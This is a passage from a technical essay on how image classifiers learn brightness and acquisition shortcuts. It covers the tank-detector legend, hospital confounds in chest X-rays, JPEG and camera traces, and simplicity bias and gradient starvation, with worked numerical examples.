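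Equipment can also link brightness to labels, when one class comes mostly from a single camera or hospital. The link can be even stronger when a developer takes each class from a separate existing collection, because every systematic difference between the two collections then predicts the label. Such differences are easy to detect. In a 2011 experiment summarised in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to predict which of several public datasets an image came from, and it did better than chance. A car detector trained on ImageNet scored 57 per cent on ImageNet's cars but 36 per cent on cars from another dataset, PASCAL.

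Processing photographs after they are taken can link an image property to a label even if the two were unrelated in the original scene. An editor might brighten the pictures in one folder, or a website might compress one set of files more heavily than another. The same essay mentions an older type of PASCAL classifier that recognised horses by the copyright watermark on their photographs, while a CNN tested on the same images used the correct parts.

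Chance alone can link brightness to labels in a small dataset. Suppose a developer has five photographs of each of two classes, and each photograph is bright or dim with equal probability. The chance that brightness separates the classes perfectly is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. But photographs have many irrelevant properties, and with 500 independent ones of this kind, the chance that at least one separates the classes perfectly is 62 per cent. Adding photographs quickly removes these chance links, but not a link that comes from the way the developer collects photographs, because each new batch repeats it.

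### The tank detector

The best-known example of a brightness shortcut probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. The network sorted the researchers' own test photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on a new set. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

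*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of retellings and finds that they differ on almost everything. Depending on the version, the events take place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. Some versions have the tanks in sunshine and the empty scenes under cloud, and others have the reverse. The network learns to detect clouds, shadows, the time of day or the colour of the sky. None of the retellings leads back to a report by anyone who took part.

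The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did much to spread the story in 1992. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman looked for its source and noticed that Dreyfus called it a "legend" in an article that year and cited nothing. In a book published the same year, Dreyfus told it in nearly the same words but left out "legend". Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, told the version closest to a pure brightness shortcut in 2011. He said someone had developed two rolls of film differently, which made one set of pictures slightly darker, and the network simply measured the total amount of light. Minsky gave no names, place or date.

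The story of the tank-detecting network most likely began with a question from an audience. In an email reproduced in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker described a network that detected tanks. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He didn't mention anyone checking whether this explanation was right.

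In 1964, Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall published work from a real project to detect tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* conjectures that Fredkin heard a talk about this project. If so, his objection may have been wrong, because the researchers first passed their photographs through a Laplacian, a filter that compares each pixel with its neighbours. The filter's weights sum to zero, so it cancels any constant added to every pixel, and a 1962 project report noted that it removed the absolute level of brightness.

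The essay also argues that a modern CNN is unlikely to fail in exactly this way. Developers often standardise each image, vary the brightness during training, and start from a network that has already learned to recognise many kinds of objects. These are good reasons to doubt that overall brightness alone would fool a carefully trained network, but weaker reasons to doubt that the weather would. Clouds also soften shadows and reduce the contrast between sunlit and shaded surfaces, and standardising an image can't restore the missing shadows.

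### Chest X-rays

Medicine has documented cases with the same structure as the tank story. In these cases, different classes came disproportionately from different sources, and networks used the source to predict the class.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana. This difference made the hospital a strong predictor of pneumonia.

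Zech and colleagues measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen sick patient's image above a randomly chosen healthy patient's, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data, about 91 per cent of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only 20 per cent of those without it did. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining any lungs, therefore orders about 73 per cent of the pairs of sick and healthy patients correctly. Another 25 per cent are ties, which brings the AUC to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

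A CNN trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, which means much of its combined score came from ranking one hospital's images above the other's. Another CNN, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images.

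Because hospitals differ in many ways, Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5 per cent of all patients had pneumonia. In the balanced set, the rate was 5 per cent at both hospitals. In others, it was 9 per cent at one and 1 per cent at the other, or 9.9 and 0.1 per cent. When the rates differed about tenfold, networks did better than the balanced network on new images from the two hospitals, but no better on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the correlation in the training data caused the shortcut, but it doesn't identify the cue the networks used. Heatmaps highlighted, among other regions, the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, and Zech and colleagues say they couldn't fully determine what else distinguished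 the hospitals.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some developers built X-ray datasets in which the positive and negative images came from entirely different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated one in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its 408 positive images came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and websites, and its 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. A CNN did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models did no better, and the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

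DeGrave and colleagues altered X-rays to find the cues behind the predictions. When they swapped the letters marking the patient's left or right side between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predictions shifted towards the class in which each style of letter was more common. Swapping random patches of the same size shifted them less. They also trained a second network to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. This network changed the density of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19, but also the density at the borders of the image, which reflects how the patient stood and which way the beam ran. A change in pixel brightness was therefore a core feature in the lungs but a spurious one at the borders.

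Taking both positive and negative X-rays from a single region didn't solve the problem. When the team trained networks on images from hospitals around Valencia, they again did much worse on outside images. A network can also do well on outside images while relying on a shortcut. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both of the team's datasets, so a network could learn that shortcut from one dataset and use it on the other without losing accuracy. A developer who identified shortcuts only by poor generalisation would miss it.

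Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, came closer to measuring brightness. They studied contrast and sharpness, which vary with the X-ray machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software. Contrast is the spread between light and dark, so it changes when every pixel value is multiplied by a constant, but not when a constant is added. They altered the contrast of a random half of 46,894 X-rays of healthy patients and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because no disease was present, the network could learn only contrast. They trained another network to detect sharpness in the same way.

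They then applied these "shortcut detectives" to COVID-19 datasets. An AUC near 0.5 means that contrast or sharpness doesn't separate sick from healthy patients.

| Dataset | AUC from contrast | AUC from sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx (public, images from many sources) | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| MIDRC (United States, many institutions) | 0.53 | 0.45 |

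To test whether COVID-19 itself changes the contrast of the lungs, the team used X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where sick and healthy patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. The contrast detector scored between 0.47 and 0.49 on these images, depending on the type of network, so the disease alone did not trigger it. A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on COVIDx but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets in the table. One trained on the Henry Ford images scored 0.78 on Henry Ford images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same three. COVIDx may contain other shortcuts too, so the whole drop can't be attributed to contrast and sharpness.

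Medical image classifiers usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, as Zech's and DeGrave's did. Pretraining didn't prevent those classifiers from learning shortcuts, which weakens the essay's argument that it protects modern networks. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why so few COVID-19 imaging models were fit for clinical use.

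### Traces of cameras and compression

Large collections of ordinary photographs contain fainter links between labels and acquisition traces, which are slight patterns that a camera, its settings or later processing leaves in the pixels. For example, JPEG compression, the most common way to shrink photographs, discards fine detail according to the quality setting. People rarely notice the difference between two high settings.

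Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) showed in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that networks retain traces of how an image was made or processed. They took 47 visual encoders, which are networks trained to convert an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, and trained a simple classifier to identify the traces from these numbers. With image-and-text encoders such as CLIP, the classifier could tell apart six levels of JPEG compression with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

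Guessing the camera is harder to test fairly, because a classifier can recognise a camera used mainly for birds from the birds in its pictures. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95 per cent of each picture, which left too little for the encoders to recognise objects. With every image-and-text encoder, the classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20 per cent of the time, and with some more than 30 per cent. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11 per cent of the time. The classifier also predicted exposure and other camera settings better than chance. The encoders therefore contain information about the camera and its settings, but a network can use this information as a shortcut only if it is correlated with the labels.

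In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) used Cramér's V to measure the association between JPEG settings and class labels. It was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual version, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger one with about 21,000 classes. They call the values low and hard to interpret, and focus on the difference between them.

Part of each value may be due to chance. When there are more classes than JPEG settings, an uncorrected V comes to about √((number of classes − 1)/number of images) even if class and JPEG setting are unrelated. This chance value is about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k, with 1.28 million training images, and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k, with roughly 14 million. Subtracting its square from the square of each V and taking the square root leaves about 0.04 for ImageNet-1k and 0.05 for ImageNet-21k. The link is still stronger in ImageNet-21k, but it is weak in both.

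Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to these traces. To measure sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues gave each test image the label of the most similar stored images. In one condition, the stored images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image and all others had a different one. The other condition reversed this. The gap in accuracy between the two conditions measures how much the trace interferes with recognizing the object. For a ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet-1k, the gap was 2.7 percentage points, so the natural effect was small. The comparison with ImageNet-21k is only suggestive, because the two groups of networks also differed in the number of images and classes, and slightly in how they were trained.

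A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The team assigned each ImageNet-1k class one of 22 JPEG settings, then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. V is roughly equal to p in this design, so the original dataset's V of 0.047 is similar to tying the setting to the class in about 5 per cent of images. Even at p = 100 per cent, about 45 classes share each setting, so the setting can't identify a class by itself, but it can rule out most classes.

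At p = 0, the classifier could hardly detect JPEG settings, but the networks became more sensitive to them as p rose. With strong correlations, the networks' accuracy fell on the original test images and rose on test images recompressed in the same way as the training images. The networks had come to rely on compression as evidence for the class, so a test set with the same link overstated their performance. Stojnić and colleagues found the same pattern with two vision transformers, and again when they tied the class to image resizing instead of compression.

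Training with strong JPEG correlations also made it easier to recover resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture from the networks, although the team had not tied these traces to the labels. In a network trained on the original images, information about compression grew in the early layers and declined in the deeper ones, but in a network trained with strong correlations, it kept growing. A link between labels and one acquisition trace may therefore make a network more sensitive to low-level signals in general, although the experiment didn't test whether average brightness is among them.

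To study camera settings, the team used LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. About 40 million images in their version included a record of the camera settings, and the team sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Weddings and eyewear differed in aperture, and birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. The team selected three sets of 6.4 million images each, in which the correlation (V) between topics and a combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO (the sensor's sensitivity setting) was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The middle value reflects the natural correlation. The type of camera consistently interfered most with networks trained on the most correlated set, and tended to interfere least with those trained on the least correlated set.

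Cameras usually lengthen the exposure when there is less light, so the difference in exposure time between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens doesn't mean that one group is brighter. If a kitchen has one sixteenth of the light of a sunny meadow, an exposure of 1/100 of a second in the kitchen records as much light as one of 1/1,600 of a second in the meadow, with the other settings unchanged. The two photographs can have the same average pixel value and still differ in noise or motion blur. Two photographs taken with identical settings can also differ greatly in brightness.

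These experiments therefore concern acquisition in general. Stojnić and colleagues do not report average brightness by class, and Zhang and colleagues tested contrast and sharpness instead. For ordinary photographs, the closest results are earlier findings, cited by Stojnić and colleagues, that the distribution of colours in an image correlates with what it shows. Measuring the link between brightness and labels directly would be simple. One would average each photograph's pixel values, sort the averages into bands from dark to bright, and compute V between the bands and the labels, as in the dog and cat table.

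## Why training favours a simple cue such as brightness

Networks often learn to rely on the easiest predictive property and neglect harder ones, a tendency that researchers call simplicity bias. The brightness rule scores 80 per cent on the dog and cat photographs. A network that recognised dogs by their shape could score higher and would also have a lower loss, but training may still favour brightness. A single step of gradient descent shows how this bias can begin.

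### The first step of training

Suppose a classifier receives only two numbers for each photograph. The shape cue is +1 for every dog and −1 for every cat. The brightness cue is +3 or −3, and its sign matches the label in 95 per cent of the photographs. Logistic regression, one of the simplest trainable classifiers, multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the products to get a logit z. It answers "dog" if z is positive. With y = +1 for dogs and y = −1 for cats, the loss on one photograph is log(1 + e^(−yz)). Gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate, a number that sets the size of the steps, times the average over all photographs of

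y × (value of the cue) × 1/(1 + e^(yz))

If both weights start at zero, z is 0 and the last factor is ½ for every photograph. The average push on the brightness weight is ½ × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35, and the push on the shape weight is ½ × 1 = 0.5. After one step, the brightness weight is 2.7 times the shape weight. Because the brightness values are also three times as large, brightness contributes 8.1 times as much to the logit as shape does. In the 5 per cent of photographs where the cues conflict, brightness outweighs shape and the classifier gets the label wrong, although shape is the more reliable cue.

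Training favours brightness here because the brightness cue takes larger values than the shape cue. If both took the values ±1, then after one step brightness would have a weight of 0.45 and shape a weight of 0.5, and the classifier would get every photograph right.

In real photographs, brightness can be a large cue because it affects every pixel. When a linear classifier on raw pixels starts from zero and the classes are equally common, its weights after the first training step are proportional to the difference between the average dog picture and the average cat picture. Animals appear in many places and poses, so averaging blurs their outlines, but a difference in brightness remains. As with the CIFAR image brightened by 8 steps, a small offset in each pixel adds up to a large L2 norm. The example also makes shape easier to use than it is in practice, because it supplies shape as a single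 number. A real network has to compute that number from edges and parts, over several layers, before it can give shape any weight.

### What longer training changes

The factor 1/(1 + e^(yz)) is close to 0 for photographs that the classifier gets right with confidence, and close to 1 for those it gets confidently wrong. As the classifier becomes confident about the bright dogs and dim cats, the conflicting photographs therefore account for a growing share of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, brightness contributes about 2.4 to the logit after 50 steps and shape about 0.7. The contribution of brightness then shrinks, and after more than 200 steps shape overtakes it, so the classifier gets the conflicting photographs right too. Brightness eventually settles at about 1.5, while the contribution of shape keeps growing. A developer who stopped training after 50 steps would have a classifier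 that is 95 per cent accurate but relies on brightness whenever the cues conflict.

This correction depends on the conflicting photographs. If brightness matched the label every time, each training step would change the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1, and their contributions would stay at 9 to 1 however long training lasted. The training set would contain no dim dogs, and the trained classifier would label a photograph of one as a cat.

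In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph, then trained an ordinary deep network on them. The network correctly classified 100 per cent of new test pictures altered in the same way, but only 43.2 per cent of the unaltered originals. Guessing would score 50 per cent on equal numbers of dogs and cats. The originals contained everything needed to tell the animals apart, so the network must have relied almost entirely on brightness.

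### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the cause gradient starvation. Once one cue makes the classifier confident, the factor 1/(1 + e^(yz)) shrinks on every image that contains the cue, so the other cues in those images lose their training signal. The factor is 0.5 at yz = 0 and 0.007 at yz = 5, about 75 times smaller.

They also derived a bound for a simple network with one hidden layer, under strong assumptions. Suppose every image of a class contains one feature, and a fraction λ of them also contains another that is equally conclusive. If λ is 0.1 and training stops when the network is 99.99 per cent confident on the class, the network will be at most 72 per cent confident on an image that contains only the rarer feature. In their brightness experiment, the light was present in every picture, while whiskers or a particular outline appeared in only some.

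Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a formal definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data, and z_j* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

so strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the same training images contain some of each. The proof covers very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their weights, trained on two classes with the cross-entropy loss, which is the logistic loss used above.

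Pezeshki and colleagues showed how starvation can make a classifier fragile by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When the crescents interlocked, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift left just enough room for a straight line between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Its boundary then ran very close to the points, so moving a point slightly could change its classification. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding common forms of regularisation (methods meant to stop a network from fitting accidents of the training data) did not restore the curved boundary.

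Their best-known test, on coloured handwritten digits, is weaker evidence than it looks that training favours simple cues. The network had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the colour, red or green, matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training images. In the test images it matched in only 10 per cent, and accuracy fell from 91.1 to 23.7 per cent. But 25 per cent of the dataset's labels were deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit predicted the recorded label only 75 per cent of the time. Colour was the better predictor in training, so any method that simply minimised training errors would have preferred it.

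The team then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that the training signal disappears. Accuracy on the test images rose to 68.4 per cent, close to the 73.0 per cent of a network trained on grey digits. The new network did exactly as badly as the ordinary one on coloured images without a digit, which shows that it had still learned the colour. But it had also learned the shape, which now influenced its predictions more than colour did. The team chose the strength of the penalty using the test images, so a developer without such images might do worse.

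Starvation can also be useful when the dominant cue holds wherever people use the classifier, because ignoring weaker cues keeps the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training set. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the harmful case to a student with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. The arrows are always right within the book, so a student who follows them has no reason to learn chess.

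### Simple cues in controlled datasets

Testing whether networks prefer simple cues requires a definition of "simple". *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a cue as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible using only that cue. In the paper's "linear" cue, one class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In a "k-slab" cue, the classes alternate in k separate bands, which requires k − 1 pieces, or four for five bands. Average brightness is as simple as a cue can be on this measure, because it is a weighted sum of the pixels and needs only one threshold.

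Most of their synthetic examples have 50 coordinates, one with a simple cue and 49 with harder ones. Each cue predicts the label perfectly by itself. A random rotation mixes the coordinates, so the simple cue can't be read from any single input number. For an image version, they placed a handwritten digit above a photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in one class always combined a 0 with a car, and those in the other always combined a 1 with a truck.

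To test whether a trained network uses a particular cue, they replaced that cue in each test example with the one from another example picked at random, and left the rest alone. The network's accuracy falls to chance if it relies on the cue and stays the same if it ignores it.

Randomising the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance on the synthetic data. Randomising all the harder cues at once had no effect on accuracy and almost none on the logits, even when there were 249 harder cues and only one simple one. Four standard CNNs trained on the stacked images also used the digit and ignored the vehicle. The networks could learn the harder cues. When the team removed the simple cue from the synthetic data, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100 per cent accuracy, and one of the CNNs distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when given only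 the photographs.

The networks preferred the simple cue even when it was less reliable. In another dataset, the linear cue could support at most 95 per cent accuracy, while every 7-slab cue still supported 100 per cent. Brightness and shape had the same reliabilities in the worked example, where longer training eventually corrected the classifier, but it did not correct these networks. They reached between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent on the training data but only about 95 per cent on new data, and randomisation showed that they used the noisy linear cue alone. Longer training probably failed because a large network can memorise the training examples that its shortcut gets wrong, which logistic regression with two weights cannot do. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and two other settings did not solve the problem.

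Relying on one cue also leaves a network open to small-norm attacks. If a classifier used all d coordinates, its margin, the distance from the examples to the boundary, could grow in proportion to √d, and an attacker would have to change many coordinates to flip its answer. If the classifier uses only the linear cue, with its boundary at zero, subtracting slightly more than 1 from that cue flips every positive example, whatever d is. Shah and colleagues searched for universal perturbations, single changes that make a model misclassify many different inputs when added to them. Nearly all of the norm of the small perturbations they found was in the simple cue.

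| Training data | Simple cue | Harder cues | Share of the perturbation on the simple cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | One linear coordinate | 49 five-slab coordinates | 99.6% |
| Synthetic | One five-slab coordinate | 49 seven-slab coordinates | 99.9% |
| Stacked images | Handwritten digit | Car or truck | 99.3% |

On the synthetic data, different types of network had essentially the same universal perturbation, which would be expected if they all relied on the same cue. Adversarial training, which attacks the images anew at every step, made the networks somewhat more robust but did not make them use the harder cues.

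### A theorem for networks with one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved that a one-hidden-layer network prefers a linear cue to a 3-slab cue on one specific dataset. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to a family of datasets in which the cues vary independently of each other within each class. Brightness and pose would meet this condition if bright and dim dog pictures showed the same range of poses. In these datasets, exactly one cue can separate the classes with a single cut, and at least one other cue separates them perfectly but needs a more complicated boundary.

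According to the theorem, training ends with a classifier whose output depends only on the linear cue, however many harder cues there are. The theorem assumes a ReLU network of unlimited width, a particular scale of starting weights, the cross-entropy loss, and training that converges. The linear cue must also be large enough that its values lie at least 1 from zero, on a scale where the other cues take values such as −1, 0 and 1.

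Earlier work had already shown that, under these conditions, training tends towards the classifier with the largest margin. The margin here is the smallest correct logit that a network can achieve for a fixed total size of its weights. Such a classifier ignores useful cues because weight placed on a harder cue adds less to that minimum. A network can have the largest margin and still be fooled by a small change to the image, because this margin doesn't measure how far an attacker has to change the image. The theorem describes the end point of training, so training for longer can't make the network use the other cues. The theorem does not apply to ordinary dog and cat photographs, where brightness separates the classes imperfectly.

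Morwani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real images. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to turn each photograph into 2,048 numbers, then trained a small network on those numbers. One of their datasets was Waterbirds, which places cut-out birds on land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. The small network scored 91.9 per cent. It still scored 91.5 per cent when the team kept each photograph's values along only three directions in the 2,048-dimensional space and took the rest from another random photograph. When they replaced only the values along those three directions, the score fell to 62.5 per cent. A second network, trained on what remained after removing the three directions, also reached high accuracy, so the first had left useful information unused. The experiment doesn't show whether the three directions represent the background, the bird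 or a mixture.

### Predictive cues and available cues

Shah's definition of simplicity leaves out the size of a cue, even though size decided the outcome of the worked example. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how often the cue gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from its input. It depends on how large the cue is or how often it is repeated, and on how many nonlinear steps it takes to recover.

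Researchers generated data with a core cue that was right 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often, and varied how strongly each appeared in the input. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, since some use of a shortcut can be justified. When the cues were equally predictive, networks preferred the one that appeared more strongly. When the shortcut appeared strongly enough, networks preferred it even though it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers.

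Linear models showed little of this bias. They start out favouring the larger cue, as in the worked example, but can lose that preference with further training. When the classes overlap, as they did in this data, the best linear rule doesn't depend on a cue's scale, because tripling the cue can be offset by dividing its weight by three. Hermann and colleagues derive a different result for wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. These networks are more sensitive to the cue with the larger value of a × μ, where a is the cue's size and μ rises with its predictivity. A cue that is right 95 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.64, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time has a μ of 2.33. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable cue if that cue is more than about 1.4 times as large. The derivation uses several approximations, and it gives the direction of the bias but not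 its size.

In images, a cue is more available if it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image and let the colour of each shape predict the label. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it predicted the label less reliably. On Waterbirds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, and recognised the birds better when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour. Overall brightness should also be highly available, because it covers the whole image and takes only a sum to extract, but none of these tests varied it.

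Predictivity and availability are hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability inside networks and found that it rose as the shortcut became more strongly correlated with the label. A stronger correlation may therefore make a network more likely to rely on a shortcut, because the shortcut becomes both more accurate and easier to learn.

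### How far the results carry over

Shah and colleagues built their datasets to show the effect, using unusual images such as a digit stacked on a truck, and they conjecture that it extends to other data. Few natural cues are both trivially simple and perfectly reliable. Similarly, in the JPEG experiments described earlier, networks relied heavily on compression only when the correlation was much stronger than the natural one. Less artificial photographs do show a milder version of the problem. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 0.85 per cent of the training images showed blond men. It scored 94.6 per cent overall but 40.4 per cent on blond men.

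A more basic objection is that these tests measure only a network's answers, which don't reveal everything it has learned. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took networks that relied on shortcuts and retrained only the final layer, using images in which the spurious correlation no longer held. The networks then relied far less on the shortcuts. Since the earlier layers had not changed, they must already have extracted the core features, and the original final layer had given them too little weight. The same could be true of the network that Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested. It would have scored just as badly if it had learned the animals' features but given them almost no weight, so its score of 43.2 per cent doesn't establish their conclusion that it had not learned to recognise the animals at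 all.

Pretraining makes a network more likely to use shape, because the network starts with shape features. But Hermann and colleagues also found the preference for backgrounds in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

The strength of the bias also depends on the learning rate. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that networks relied less on spurious cues when trained at high learning rates, as long as the rate was not so high that training broke down. One of their datasets shows two handwritten digits side by side. The dimmer digit on the left determines the label, and the brighter one on the right matches it in 97.5 per cent of the training images. The spurious cue is the right-hand digit rather than brightness itself, but brightness gives that digit larger pixel values, like the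 factor of 3 in the worked example. Networks trained at high rates did better on test images in which the two digits were unrelated. The same trend appeared in several CNNs and in a vision transformer trained on photographs of celebrities. The published plots rescale each measure to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. High learning rates make the logits grow quickly while the network still relies on the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut gives every image a logit of 2 for the class it favours, and is wrong on 2.5 per cent of them. Each correctly classified image has a loss of 0.13 and each misclassified image has a loss of 2.13, so the misclassified images account for 30 per cent of the total. If the logits grow to 10, they account for more than 99.9 per cent, and nearly all of the training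 signal opposes the shortcut. Consistent with this, networks did better on unbiased test images if the images that conflict with the shortcut had made up a larger share of the loss at some point in training.

The result is hard to reconcile with Shah and colleagues' findings on noisy synthetic data, where adjusting the learning rate did not help. The datasets and networks differ, and no one has shown which difference matters. The proposed mechanism works only if the shortcut fails on some training images. If every dog in the training set is bright and every cat is dim, the shortcut makes no mistakes, so a higher learning rate has nothing to amplify.

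## How changing the light flips a prediction

If a network has learned a brightness shortcut, changing the light should be enough to make it fail. The argument has three premises:

1. The classifier's score depends on the brightness of the image.
2. Somebody can change the brightness while people still recognise the object.
3. The other evidence in the image, such as the animal's shape, doesn't outweigh the change.

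If all three are true, the label flips.

### A worked flip

Suppose a classifier scores photographs of dogs and cats with the formula

s = 0.1 × (B − 120) + 0.5 × T

where B is the mean brightness on the scale from 0 to 255, and T is the evidence from shape, +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "cat". A photograph of a dog with B = 126 scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the classifier gets it right.

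Darkening every pixel by d levels lowers B by d, so the score becomes 1.1 − 0.1d, which is negative when d is greater than 11. At 12 levels the score is −0.1 and the prediction becomes "cat", although the shape evidence still favors a dog. A dimmer lamp has the same effect. If it multiplies every pixel value by a gain a and T stays the same, the score is 12.6a − 11.5, which is negative for a below about 0.91.

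A shift of 12 levels has an L-infinity norm of 12/255, or 0.047, three times the usual cap of 4/255 for ImageNet photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the L2 norm of the shift is 0.047 × √150,528, or about 18. The L2 cap for CIFAR images allows a shift of 2.3 levels, which would have a norm of only 3.5 on this larger image. The darkening therefore far exceeds the limits of a small-norm attack, although a person would still see the same photograph of a dog, about a tenth dimmer.

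### Objections to the premises

The main objection to the first premise is that many classifiers barely respond to a uniform change in brightness. A network that standardises each image can't respond at all to a constant added to every pixel, unless some pixels clip. The premise therefore needs separate evidence for each network. The evidence is clear for the network that Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained on brightened dogs and darkened cats, because restoring the ordinary brightness changed its prediction on 57 per cent of the test pictures.

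The second premise fails when the change in light removes details that people need to recognise the image. Strong brightening turns pale fur a uniform white, and strong darkening leaves only a faint outline. Researchers often assume that people can still recognise the altered images, but don't test this. The premise also fails for labels such as "night street", where changing the light can change the correct answer.

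One objection to the third premise is that a network may use brightness but give shape much more weight. If the weight on T is w instead of 0.5, the prediction for the dog photograph flips only when d exceeds 6 + 10w. A weight of 5 raises the threshold from 11 levels to 56, and a weight of 12 raises it to 126, at which point the picture is black.

But this reply treats the shape evidence as fixed. In a real network, dimmer light also weakens the response to edges, so it can reduce the evidence for "dog" while strengthening the evidence for "cat". The label then flips sooner, and the brightness shortcut is only part of the cause.

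### Why imperceptible noise needs another explanation

The example also has a converse. Suppose an attacker may change each of the n numbers in an image by at most ε levels, and let δᵢ be the change to the i-th number. The mean brightness then changes by

|(δ₁ + … + δₙ)/n| ≤ (|δ₁| + … + |δₙ|)/n ≤ ε

With a cap of 2 levels, the mean can move by at most 2 levels, and only if every pixel moves in the same direction. The dog's score falls from 1.1 to 0.9 at worst, so the label stays the same.

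The attack still fails on this photograph if the classifier is made more sensitive to brightness. Raising the weight on brightness from 0.1 to 1 reduces the change needed to flip the prediction from 11 levels to 6.5. However large the weight becomes, the attacker needs at least 6 levels, which is the distance from the photograph's brightness of 126 to the threshold of 120.

Few photographs lie close enough to the threshold for a 2-level change to change the prediction. Suppose a classifier uses brightness alone, and the mean brightness of photographs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 levels. No more than about 3 per cent of photographs then lie within 2 levels of any threshold. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues described earlier, a small-norm attack with the same cap succeeded against ResNet50 in 92.9 per cent of cases, which a shortcut based on mean brightness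 alone can't explain.

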